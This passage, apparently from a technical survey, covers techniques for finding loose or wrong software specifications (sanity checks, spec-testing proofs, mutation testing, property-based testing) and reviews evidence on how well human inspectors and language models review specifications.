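| High | No postcondition depends on any input |
| High | No postcondition constrains any output |
| Medium | The postconditions constrain only part of the output |
| Low | The postconditions depend on only part of the input |

The checker gives a high-severity flag to the sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order, because that specification never mentions the input. This check requires no rules specific to sorting, since almost no method should be allowed to ignore all its inputs.

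Flags of this kind led to five of the ten bugs. One came from a high-severity flag in TrueSat, a verified program for solving logical formulas, where the specification allowed a method that builds a formula to ignore its inputs. The other four came from medium-severity flags, and Goldweber and colleagues needed less than an hour for each. In all four, the output was a data structure with many fields, and the postconditions covered only some of them.

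Two of these bugs were in Amazon's encryption library. The contracts of its top-level `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods were so loose that a version returning a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. The real code appeared to be correct, so users were not at risk, but the proof would not have protected them from a bad update.

The sanity check tests only whether a postcondition mentions a value, not how much the postcondition rules out. GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two lists would raise no flag because it mentions both lists and the result, even though it always accepts the empty list. A medium-severity flag can also be harmless, since the unconstrained field may not matter.

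### Confirming a gap with a spec-testing proof

A flag is only a hint. To confirm it, IronSpec's users write a spec-testing proof, which is a small proof about the specification for particular values. It resembles Lahiri's symbolic tests, but a person writes it and can add intermediate steps when the verifier gets stuck. This one claims that the sorting specification rejects an output with a missing element:

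```
lemma RejectsMissingElement(input: seq<int>, out: seq<int>)
  requires input == [42, 1, 500] && out == [42, 500]
  ensures !SortSpec(input, out)
{ }
```

If `SortSpec` only requires the output to be in order, Dafny fails to prove the claim. That could mean that the specification is loose or that Dafny needs help with the proof. The next step is to delete the exclamation mark, which stands for "not", and try to prove that the specification accepts the wrong output. Here the proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification is loose.

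Goldweber and colleagues planted bugs in variants of five small specifications. About half of the bugs made the specification too strict, and the rest made it too loose. Their 70 spec-testing proofs for these variants exposed every bug, and only 21 of the proofs needed extra steps, averaging 1.7 lines each. Neither the proofs that a specification rejects wrong outputs nor the proofs that it accepts right ones caught every bug alone, so a tester needs both kinds.

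Spec-testing proofs also gave the first hint of three bugs in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some are malicious. QBFT's specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. If that model restricts the attacker too much, the proof covers fewer attacks than it should.

The model allowed the attacker to copy signed votes from some kinds of message but not from others, a restriction that a real attacker would not face. Goldweber and colleagues discovered this when they tried to prove that the attacker could copy a vote from a proposal and instead proved the opposite. When they lifted the restriction, the safety proof of the whole system failed. The model also gave the attacker too much power by allowing it to use honest computers' votes that it had never received. A third bug, a loose contract for the function that creates new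 blocks, allowed even an honest computer to propose a block that already carried a full set of votes. The original proof had succeeded because the bugs largely cancelled each other out.

*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes a related check for AutoCLRS, a collection of verified algorithms. The tester writes a small program that calls a verified method on concrete values, then tries to prove from the method's specification that the test always succeeds. For example, if a test sorts [2, 1] and expects [1, 2], a specification that only requires the output to be in order is too weak to prove that the test succeeds, even if the sorting code is correct.

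### Making the specification stricter

Once code has been proved to meet its specification, the code is also evidence of what its developer wanted. If the proof still succeeds after someone makes the specification slightly stricter, the original specification allowed some behaviour that the code never shows, and the developer may have meant to forbid that behaviour.

IronSpec automates this search in five steps:

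1. It makes many copies of the specification, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, or "is not in the set" in place of "is in the set".
2. It discards every copy that is equivalent to the original or looser. The code would satisfy these anyway, so they provide no information.
3. It discards copies in which the change has made the specification vacuous, so that it holds trivially.
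4. It runs the full proof again with each remaining copy, and keeps those for which the proof succeeds.
5. It sorts the survivors by strictness and shows the developer only the strictest of each related group.

For step 2, let $S$ be the original condition and $S'$ the changed one, both applied to the values $p$. IronSpec discards $S'$ if the verifier can prove

$$\forall p.\; S(p) \Rightarrow S'(p)$$

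which means that the new condition accepts everything the old one did. For a precondition the direction is reversed. The developer then examines the behaviours that satisfy $S$ but not $S'$ and decides whether the specification should allow them.

In the sorting example, replacing `<=` with `<` requires each element to be smaller than the next. A correct sorting program fails this for any list with repeated elements, so IronSpec discards the copy. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, so the copy survives, which alerts the developer that something is wrong. IronSpec found no surviving copy for a correct sorting program, although the specification was just as loose. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to the program's extra loop invariants (intermediate conditions for the proof), which made the proofs fail. Small changes to an existing condition also seem unlikely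 to produce a missing requirement, such as the one about the list's contents.

Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. They wrote six themselves, took two with known bugs from earlier research, and took six from real systems. The table shows which technique gave the first hint of each bug in the real systems.

| System | Purpose | Bugs | First hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | Solving logical formulas | 2 | Sanity check |
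| Eth2.0 | Model of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Sanity check |
| AWS Encryption SDK | Encryption | 2 | Sanity check |
| QBFT | Agreement between computers | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
| Distributed Validator | Ethereum validation by a group of computers | 1 | Mutation of the specification |
| daisy-nfsd | File storage over a network | 1 | Mutation of the specification |

The daisy-nfsd specification had a bug that allowed a file server to always answer certain requests with an error. The system's developers already knew about the bug.

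Mutation testing produced 61 survivors across all the specifications, and Goldweber and colleagues count 13 of them (21%) as false alarms. That percentage understates the rate for the real systems, because many of the specifications contained planted bugs. All 13 false alarms came from the real systems, where they made up slightly more than half of the 25 survivors. Of the other 12, three concerned parts of QBFT's network state that the specification never used, and nine pointed to real discrepancies. Eleven of the false alarms were stricter versions of QBFT's attacker model, under which the proof naturally still succeeded. Even these had some value, because the proof would have succeeded with no attackers at all, which made Goldweber and colleagues suspect that the model was too restrictive.

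For the large systems, the search took between 80 and 191 minutes on 20 servers in parallel. A thorough set of spec-testing proofs took people from a few hours to several days, and investigating a single survivor took them from tens of minutes to hours. The daisy-nfsd bug took one to two hours, although nobody on the team was an expert in that system. People spent most of their time understanding the systems well enough to judge the hints.

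### Making the code wrong

The same search works in the other direction. A tool introduces a small fault into the code and leaves the specification alone. If the verifier rejects the changed program, called a mutant, the specification has "killed" it. If the mutant still verifies, the specification allows the change, and a person can check whether it should.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) demonstrates this on the common-elements program, which goes through the first list and adds an element to the result if the second list also contains it. If the statement that adds elements is deleted, the program always returns an empty list, but Dafny still accepts it. This exposes the same one-way implication that Lahiri found by altering outputs, without needing examples of correct outputs.

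MutDafny makes 32 kinds of change, most of them taken from existing tools for other languages. Amaral and colleagues derived ten of the changes by reading 1,475 commits in real Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes and reversing the typical corrections. They ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs, which produced 112,810 mutants. On average, the specification ruled out 79% of a program's valid mutants, and 31,515 survived in total.

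The 31,515 survivors must come from far fewer separate gaps. Amaral and colleagues chose 24 program files at random and read all 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions. Of these, 77 pointed to weak specifications, but only five different ones. Another 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so no specification could have killed them. The remaining 50 were unclear.

Four of the five weak specifications were in programs that a language model had written, and three of these had the one-way arrow. The fifth was for inserting a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would have passed. Earlier researchers had already found three of the five.

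Reading the 284 survivors took one person eight hours, or 1.7 minutes each. At that rate, reading the 13,156 survivors in methods with postconditions would take more than 370 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to use MutDafny on new code as they write it, when there are far fewer mutants to read. Running the tool takes 18 minutes per file on average.

Ji and Xu's *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* uses the project's ordinary tests to reduce the amount of reading. Their tool, FAST, checks each mutant against both the specification and the tests. If a mutant satisfies the specification but fails a test, the specification evidently leaves out a behaviour that somebody wanted.

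| Mutant verifies | Mutant passes the tests | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The specification has a gap, probably by mistake |
| Yes | Yes, and the tests cover the change | The specification has a gap, probably on purpose |
| Yes | Yes, but the tests do not cover the change | The specification has a gap, and a person must judge it |
| No | Yes | The tests may have a gap |
| No | No | Nothing to report |

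The second row is less certain than the first, because a test can run a line of code without checking its effect.

Ji and Xu first applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, a small verified program for handling payments on a blockchain. It had only 404 places that FAST could change, so the tool could try them all, making one random change at each and combining some of the changes. Sixteen mutants passed verification. Eight of these failed the tests, four of them only after the developers had extended the tests. Ji and Xu confirmed 13 gaps in the specification, and corrections followed. The other three mutants were harmless.

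One serious gap was that the specification did not require a counter in the sender's account to increase after each transaction. The program adds 1 to this counter each time, which prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction again. When FAST changed the 1 to 0, the program still passed verification.

The second program was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol, which encrypts internet connections. It had 6,772 places to change, too many to try every combination, so FAST used an evolutionary search. When mutants fail verification, FAST gives more chances for further changes to those with fewer errors than their parent or a new kind of error, and it ranks smaller changes higher. This search finds gaps that no single change would reveal. In one function, the first change made the program fail verification, but a second change elsewhere made it verify again. Together, the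 changes made the function ignore its check that the data was valid.

After 72 hours, FAST had found 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and confirmed 21 gaps. Ji and Xu deliberately favoured survivors that failed a test, so this share is weak evidence about the other 326. All 15 of the examined survivors that failed a test revealed a real gap, which supports using tests.

A verifier can also reject a mutant for the wrong reason. Verifiers often need loop invariants, and a change to the code can make an invariant false even when the specification allows the program's output. The proof then fails, which hides the gap in the specification. Ji and Xu list this as a limitation of FAST. The same problem may explain why the common-elements gap accounted for only two of the 77 revealing survivors in MutDafny's sample.

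### Vacuous proofs and coverage

A vacuous specification cannot kill any mutant. A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds trivially when A is never true. Likewise, a contract accepts any code if no input can satisfy its precondition, because there is no valid input on which the code could go wrong. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* gives the simplest example, a precondition that is just "false".

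Real cases are harder to spot. Goldweber and colleagues describe a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, whose code had been verified but still let the same money be spent twice. Part of its specification was vacuous, meaning trivially true. Manual inspection had missed the flaw, which was discovered in January 2022.

To check for a contradiction, a developer can ask the verifier to prove "false" from the assumptions alone. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions can never all hold, and everything proved from them is worthless. Conditions that are reasonable separately can still contradict each other. For example, a rule that requires both "the list is empty" and "the list has a first element" never applies. IronSpec therefore checks a changed condition together with all the conditions that call it.

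Dafny offers a related check based on static coverage. Its coverage report shows which statements and conditions the solver used in its proof, whereas ordinary test coverage shows which lines of code ran during the tests. If the proof of a postcondition doesn't use any of the code that computes the result, the postcondition may be trivial or the assumptions may contradict each other. Dafny also has an option that warns about proofs based on contradictory assumptions.

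Coverage could also make mutation testing faster. Amaral and colleagues suggest skipping code that no specification covers, because every mutant there will survive. But coverage doesn't measure how tightly a condition constrains the code. For example, proving that a sorting program's output is in order uses most of the program, yet that condition still allows the program to lose elements. Ji and Xu knew of no coverage tool for specifications, and expected one to be hard to build because nearly every piece of code seems to contribute to some proof.

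### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should hold for all values, and a program generates random values to look for a counterexample. Developers normally use this to test code, but *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test specifications in Lean before any code exists.

Their system, LeetProof, has a language model write a specification and about ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. For each test case, LeetProof then checks three properties:

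1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The expected output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

The third property detects looseness. LeetProof first tries random outputs and then small alterations of the expected output, much like Lahiri's, but it evaluates the specification on each candidate instead of trying to prove that the specification rejects it.

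Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that should return true if a list is a rotation of a sorted list, such as [3, 4, 1, 2]. The draft postcondition was "if the result is true, the list is sorted and rotated". The expected result for [1, 2, 3] is true, but the search found that the postcondition also accepts false. It requires nothing when the result is false, so a program that always returns false would pass. The correction is again to change "if" to "if and only if".

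Some conditions are hard to test this way. To refute "there is a position where the value is negative", a program would have to rule out every possible position, and random sampling can't do that. Feng and colleagues' tool looks for a bound in the formula, such as the length of the list, and then tries every position up to it. If the tool finds no bound, the condition remains hard to test.

Feng and colleagues also ran the checks on two benchmarks of Lean specifications, VERINA and CLEVER, whose reference specifications other researchers treat as correct.

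| Benchmark | Specifications | Too loose | Other problems | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 12 | 4 incorrect postconditions | 8.5% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 16 | 1 faulty program, 1 possibly incorrect specification | 11.2% |

VERINA's developers acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 problems found in their benchmark, with one still under review, and CLEVER's developers acknowledged all 18 found in theirs. In a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey write that the method helped detect underspecification in 10% of the benchmarks' specifications. That figure is slightly too high. The 34 problems make up 9.7% of the 350 specifications, but only 28 of them, or 8% of the specifications, are cases of underspecification.

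Random testing alone found 31 of the 34 problems within a day on one laptop, including 13 in VERINA that took nine minutes. Feng and colleagues found the other three in about eight hours by checking whether VERINA's specifications were equivalent to newly generated ones, with the help of Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. They had also tried Lahiri's symbolic testing in Lean, but even simple proofs took a lot of work. Symbolic testing might compare better with random testing in Dafny, where the solver handles more of the proof.

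Random testing helped less with LeetProof's own specifications. It caught two of the seven faulty ones that had passed a language model's review. The other five were all too strict, but the test cases happened to satisfy the extra restrictions. One, for example, applied a limit on the input to the output as well. Unlike the search for other outputs, the check for strictness tries only the few right answers in the test cases.

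The third property also assumes that each input has exactly one right output, so a specification that correctly accepts several outputs fails the check. A system that revises its specifications until they pass may then add restrictions that nobody asked for. Two of LeetProof's five remaining faulty specifications required a particular answer, for example by adding a rule for ties, although the task allowed several.

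### Deliberate freedom and shared mistakes

Specifications leave some behaviour open on purpose. A sorting specification shouldn't prescribe the algorithm, and a specification that fixed every detail would be a second copy of the program. Every search therefore flags some gaps that the specification's author wants to keep. In the Diem program, FAST changed a gas price (the price of running a transaction) from 0 to 1, and the changed program passed verification and the tests. The fee is the gas price multiplied by the maximum amount of gas. That maximum was 0, so the fee stayed at 0, and the specification constrained only the fee. Ji and Xu judged the gap to be intentional.

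The searches can narrow such questions but cannot settle them, because the answers depend on what the author wants. In the Distributed Validator, IronSpec mutated a 22-line condition, but a surviving mutant differed from the original in only one clause. Goldweber and colleagues could then look for a concrete behaviour that only this clause allowed, and decide whether it was acceptable. FAST's tests settle some of the questions in advance, provided that the tests reflect what the author wants.

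A mistake that the code and the specification share is harder to detect. Suppose an author wants a ranking from highest to lowest, but both the specification and the code sort from lowest to highest. The specification mentions its input and output, so the sanity check finds nothing. The code satisfies the specification exactly, so stricter specifications fail the proof and faulty programs fail verification, just as they would if the specification were correct. Property-based testing would find the mistake only if the expected outputs were in the order the author wants.

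Ji and Xu's method assumes that such shared mistakes are rare. They argue that separate teams usually write the specification, the code and the tests of a verified program, and are unlikely to make the same mistake. A coding agent that writes all three from one reading of a request removes that protection. If it misreads "ranking", none of the four searches will find the mistake.

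## Review by people and by language models

A reviewer who knows that the author wanted the highest score first can catch the misread ranking by reading one line of the specification. Review needs no code, tests or verifier, and it works on plain English, which the searches in the previous section cannot handle. But when a reviewer reports no faults, it is hard to tell whether the specification is good or the reviewer read it carelessly.

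In free reading, a reviewer notes whatever looks wrong. A checklist adds a fixed set of questions, usually the same for every reviewer. With assigned perspectives, each reviewer reads in a particular role and often has to produce something from the text. Kiro's requirement for deleting a property from an online platform, described in the first section, shows the difference. A reviewer in the role of tester would try to write a test for a property with active leases and find no expected result in the text. A reviewer designing the database would have to decide whether a deleted property keeps its record, and would find the contradiction between removing it and keeping it for audits. A free reader might notice both problems or neither.

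### Experiments with human inspectors

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared these ways of reading in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. They had 48 computer science graduate students work in teams of three, with each team inspecting two requirements documents. Some teams read freely and some used a checklist. In the others, each member followed a separate procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or ambiguous and missing functions.

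The scenario teams found a larger share of the known faults than the other teams. Their members were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered, and no worse at finding the rest. The checklist teams did no better than the free readers. The meetings where teams pooled their findings brought no net gain, because the new faults found in discussion only offset those that one member had noticed but the team failed to report. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment in 1998 with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, and the three methods ranked the same as before.

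Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested assigning reviewers roles instead of classes of fault to look for. Developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements as a user, a designer or a tester, and also in their usual way. Teams that combined the three perspectives found significantly more of the faults than teams reading in their usual way.

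The reason for the benefit is less clear. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) assigned 30 students to the same three roles and found that the faults they detected did not differ significantly between roles. If that holds generally, the benefit comes mainly from making reviewers build a test, a design or a user's procedure from the text, and less from dividing the faults among specialists.

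All of these experiments scored reviewers against a list of faults that the researchers already knew. They therefore show which way of reading finds more of the faults that somebody can find. They don't show how many clear but wrong requirements every reader would miss.

### The review steps in Spec Kit

Spec-driven development has revived this kind of review, with an agent doing part of it. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that introduced Spec Kit, compares coding agents to literal-minded programming partners who need unambiguous instructions. The kit has three commands for examining the text before any code exists. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* explains them using a small example application, Taskify, in which a team moves tasks between columns on a board.

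| Command | When the developer runs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Before the technical plan | The agent asks about underspecified points and writes the answers into the specification |
| Checklist | After the plan, before the split into tasks | The agent generates quality criteria for the requirements, and a reviewer ticks those that the text meets |
| Analyze | After the split into tasks, before the code | The agent reports conflicts, gaps and ambiguities across the specification, the plan and the tasks, and changes nothing |

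The developer can focus the clarify step on one area. For Taskify, the guide suggests task cards, specifically how their status changes, who may comment on them and how users are assigned to them.

A tick on the checklist means that a requirement is complete, clear and consistent enough, not that anyone has implemented it. Before writing code, the agent looks for unticked items and, if it finds any, asks the developer whether to proceed. GitHub reserves the ticks on these custom checklists for the reviewer. But the agent maintains the kit's built-in requirements checklist itself when it carries out the commands for writing and clarifying the specification, so it judges its own draft.

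The three steps compare the specification with different things, which limits what each can find. Suppose Taskify's author wants people to delete only their own comments, but the specification lets everyone delete any comment. The agent derives the plan and the tasks from the specification, so they will probably repeat the mistake, and the analyze step will find no conflict. A reviewer working through the checklist may find the sentence clear. The clarify step asks the author only about points that the agent recognises as open, and this one looks settled. A reviewer who is the author, or who knows what the author wants, can catch the mistake by reading for meaning as well as quality.

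The guide recommends the three steps for production features and omits them from its shorter path for small features. It gives no figures for how many faults the steps catch.

### EPIC as a basis for a checklist

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic current basis for a checklist. It describes 40 practices in ten quality dimensions, which it groups into four categories. The questions in the table paraphrase the main concern of each dimension.

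| Category | Dimension | Practices | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Unambiguous | 5 | Is there a number and a condition for every limit, and a mark on every open decision? |
| Expressive | Singular | 5 | Is each requirement a single obligation? |
| Expressive | Verifiable | 4 | Is it clear how to check each requirement, and when the checking is finished? |
| Precise | Dependency control | 4 | Is it clear what must already exist, and what happens if it fails? |
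| Precise | Complete | 5 | Are errors, edge cases and operating constraints all there? |
| Interpretable | Conforming | 3 | Do the documents follow the project's template and number their requirements? |
| Interpretable | Consistent | 4 | Does each term mean the same thing in every document? |
| Interpretable | Comprehensible | 3 | Can a newcomer find out what the product is and where the details are? |
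| Compartmentalized | Scope discipline | 3 | Is the required behaviour separate from decisions about how to build it? |
| Compartmentalized | Implementation-planning information | 4 | Do the plan and tasks give the technical context and link back to the requirements? |

A requirement from one of the projects studied, a tool for querying computer networks, illustrates the "unambiguous" dimension. Results must arrive within five seconds, on networks of up to 500 devices, for any table listed in the specification. Requiring only "fast" results would have left the time limit, network size and tables unspecified.

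Claudino and colleagues took seven of the dimensions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for software requirements. They added the other three after studying the documentation of nine kits for spec-driven development, because the standard does not cover the plans and task lists that accompany a specification in these kits. They then searched GitHub for projects whose specifications guide coding agents and kept 114 of 850 candidates. Two researchers scored each project from 0 to 3 on every dimension. For each dimension, they coded what the documents in the top-scoring fifth of projects had in common, covering 5,675 passages in all. They sorted the codes into the 40 practices, and a review of 30 practitioner guides found no others.

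The scoring also tested human review on a small scale. Before dividing up most of the projects, the two researchers scored 36 of them independently, in two rounds. They gave the same score 80% of the time in the first round and 83% in the second. So people with a detailed rubric can largely agree about how well a specification is written, although their agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right.

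Fifteen practitioners then rated the practices, and a majority endorsed each one. One practitioner, however, thought that stating exact quantities had become unnecessary because the AI now works them out. Another doubted that anyone would read all the tracing documents that agents generate, which would be a serious problem for any review that depends on them. A third observed that teams follow the checks that can block their process.

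It is less clear whether specifications that score well lead to better software. In the top third of projects by score, 11.8% of commits (recorded changes to the code) were bug fixes, against 20.4% in the bottom third. The top third also had simpler code. But an automatic analyser counted almost the same typical number of bugs per thousand lines in both groups, 0.235 in the top third and 0.248 in the bottom third. Claudino and colleagues treat these associations as hypotheses, with good reason. The typical project had 12.5 contributors in the top third and three in the bottom third, so the scores may partly reflect larger, more organised teams. The count of bug fixes also depends on how people word their commit messages.

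A specification can satisfy all 40 practices and still require the wrong thing. The five-second limit would score just as well if the author had needed one second. EPIC helps judge whether the text is precise enough for somebody to notice such an error, which is useful if somebody then looks for it. The inspection experiments suggest giving each reviewer one or two EPIC dimensions and a procedure, such as writing a test for every requirement, which would be closer to the condition that worked. Giving every reviewer the whole list would repeat the checklist condition, which did no better than free reading.

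### People reading logic and tests

People may misread a formal specification, even though it has one exact meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people understand signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions that unfold over time, such as keeping away from an opponent until some goal is reached. The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of STL constraints would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag.

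On average, the participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They leaned towards approval, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because a rejected specification gets a second look while an approved one goes into use. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

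Temporal conditions in a game are harder to picture than the contract of a sorting method, so the 45% should not be applied to Dafny or Verus. But experts make the same kind of error there. Lahiri reports five mistakes that people missed and automatic tests exposed: three specifications that reviewers had labelled wrongly and two inconsistencies caused by copying errors. One of the three was the common-elements specification. Its one-way arrow is one character short of the correct version, and it reads as "the result contains elements that are in both lists", which sounds like a correct description of the task.

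Careful review by outsiders can find mistakes that a system's developers missed. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, through code review and testing. The study found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, and most of the others arose at the interface between verified and unverified code, where the verified code relied on false assumptions. It found no bugs in the verified protocols.

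Tests can also be specifications, and the history of SWE-bench, a widely used set, shows that a large human review can leave many of their flaws in place. SWE-bench gives an agent a problem report from a real Python project and uses the project's tests to check the agent's fix. Some of those tests require details that the report never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers for each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

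In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, and all of them had passed the earlier review. The rate among the 138 is high partly because of how OpenAI chose them, since models will keep failing a task with an impossible test. That choice also explains why the second review found so many flaws, since the reviewers looked where capable models had repeatedly failed. An audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of similar tasks, also found tests that reject correct solutions.

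### How well models review

Human review is slow. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that checking an agent's work by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Language models are the obvious substitute, and at least one study has cleanly measured how well they review formal specifications.

Agarwal and colleagues tested model-written specifications for 581 contest problems. They also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge whether each of its own specifications was correct, given the problem statement and a few of the official tests. The comparison covers the 527 specifications that compiled.

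| The model's judgement | Passed all the tests | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The model missed 49 of the 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, or 25.7%. It also flagged 26 of the 336 that passed, or 7.7%, though some of these may have faults that the tests missed. The review reduced the share of wrong specifications from 36% overall to 14% among those the model approved.

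The value of an alarm depends on how many specifications are wrong. In this experiment, about 85% of the model's alarms were justified. Suppose a better author gets 900 specifications out of 1,000 right, and the reviewer's two error rates stay the same. The reviewer would flag 74 of the 100 wrong specifications and approve the other 26. It would also flag about 70 of the 900 right ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. A better author's remaining mistakes would probably be subtler, so the reviewer would miss more of them. A developer who has looked into several false alarms in a row may also stop taking alarms seriously.

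The conditions favoured the model in one important respect, because contest problems come with a full and careful statement, which gave the reviewer something reliable to check the specification against. A reviewer of a plain-language specification often has nothing to compare it with.

There is less evidence on plain-language requirements. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) surveys research on AI tools that look for ambiguity in feature requests, financial specifications and system policies, for missing content in data-processing agreements, and for conflicting requirements. Most of this research treats each task separately, with its own data, and error rates on one kind of document are a poor guide to error rates on another. There is very little evidence on how many false alarms a developer should expect from a general reviewer of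 feature specifications. The older models that Larbi and colleagues tested were poor at separating clear task descriptions from flawed ones, but the test's score combines missed flaws with false alarms.

Claudino and colleagues packaged the EPIC framework as a skill, a file of instructions that a coding agent can load. In review mode, the agent scores each dimension from 0 to 3 and has to cite passages that support the score, so a person can at least check its reasoning. It also has to separate practices that don't apply to a feature from information that is missing, which is a sensible guard against false alarms. In one demonstration, the agent revised a project's instructions, which required a file that only a setup step creates but never mentioned that step. The agent added the step and turned the undecided policies into questions for the author. Claudino and colleagues present this as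 an example of how the skill works, and they also have not measured how reliably it scores or revises specifications.

### What the reviewer compares the text with

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that much AI review is circular. A model that reviews another model's code without a separate specification has only the code to go by, so it can check whether the code makes sense but not whether it does what somebody wanted. If both models learned from similar data, the reviewer also tends to share the first model's mistaken assumptions. Zietsman proposes writing executable specifications first and using AI review only for faults they cannot cover, such as structural problems.

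Relying on a specification means that the specification needs review too. A model that has the specification but no other record of what was intended can judge whether the text is clear and coherent. However, it is likely to read an ambiguous passage the same way the drafting model did, and it has no grounds for objecting to a passage that is clear but wrong.

Zietsman tested the argument on code in three small experiments. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug per function, and the models reviewed each function five times. In the first, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a search loop that stops too early, and Claude found all of them every time. Shared training did not prevent this, because anyone who knows programming can see that such code is wrong.

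The second experiment used five bugs that each break a convention of a particular trade. Claude found three of them in all five runs, apparently because the code contained hints, such as a fixed year of 365 days in an insurance calculation. It found the fourth, an error in the dilution of company shares, in four runs. It never found the fifth, a method of interpolating interest rates that is ordinary mathematics but not what bond traders use. In every run it raised an irrelevant concern about that function and then declared it correct.

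In the third experiment, Zietsman used models from other companies. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which each model found the bug.

| Convention that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which diagnosis codes can come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
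| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The results support the view that adding another model helps, but only in some cases. Adding Gemini to Claude would have caught the fuel error, in which the code swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Claude's output gave the swapped figures as the official rule in every run. Adding Codex to Claude would have caught nothing more, since the two had identical results, and neither would adding all three other models to Gemini. A second model is useful when it has information that the first lacks, and choosing one from a different company does not guarantee that.

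Zietsman calls the results directional, which is fair for 15 planted bugs. The executable scenarios used for comparison caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them to target those bugs. The experiments included no correct functions, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate. The results apply to specifications by analogy. A requirement that swapped the two fuel reserves would read as smoothly as the correct one, and a reviewer would have to know the rule to notice the error.

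An accident in the second experiment is perhaps more instructive than the planned results. In the first run, the text describing each function still stated the convention, and Claude compared the code with it. Zietsman removed the descriptions because they amounted to specifications. This suggests giving anyone who reviews a specification any available independent evidence of the intent, such as the original request, the relevant standard, an earlier version of the product or worked examples.

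A reviewer with a fresh context, meaning a new session that has not seen the drafting conversation, can notice different problems than the agent that drafted the specification. Suppose the author told the drafting agent that only managers can approve refunds, but the specification omits this rule. The drafting agent may fill in the rule whenever it rereads the text, while a fresh reviewer has a chance of noticing that the approver is missing. However, the fresh reviewer can't tell if the draft contradicts something the author said in the conversation. Including the author's original messages in the review, without the drafting agent's interpretation of them, would give the reviewer some of both advantages.

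Language models have not done well so far at reviewing work written by models. Codex missed a quarter of its faulty specifications even when given the problem statement. A model's review also missed seven faulty specifications in LeetProof, described in the previous section. In the VeriSpecGen experiments, revision by the model's own judgement helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B. Reviewing in a new session could plausibly help, but none of these experiments compared a fresh context with an old one.

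Asking reviewers narrow questions has better support, though the evidence comes from human readers. In Porter, Votta and Basili's experiment, readers told to look for a specific class of fault did better than readers with a general brief. An opinion article published by O'Reilly applies a similar idea to agents. It recommends asking a different agent to attack the draft by looking for contradictions, ambiguous terms, hidden dependencies, untestable claims and failures that the draft doesn't address. The agent should also look for ways a program could meet the written criteria but violate the intent.

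That last instruction is the most demanding because the agent must describe a concrete loophole, much like the wrong outputs that expose a loose postcondition. For the refund rule, the agent might describe a program that lets managers approve their own refunds. A developer can judge such a case in seconds, so a false alarm wastes little time. A verdict such as "the approval rules may be incomplete" takes longer to evaluate and is harder to prove wrong. The article includes no measurements of how often such prompts find real faults.

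Asking a narrower question is different from writing a more elaborate prompt. Zietsman cites a 2025 study by Jin and Chen in which models judging whether code met its plain-language requirements made more mistakes when the prompts were more complex. A reviewer pressed to explain what is wrong tends to find something, and in a 2026 follow-up, models that had to add reasoning steps often rejected correct code.

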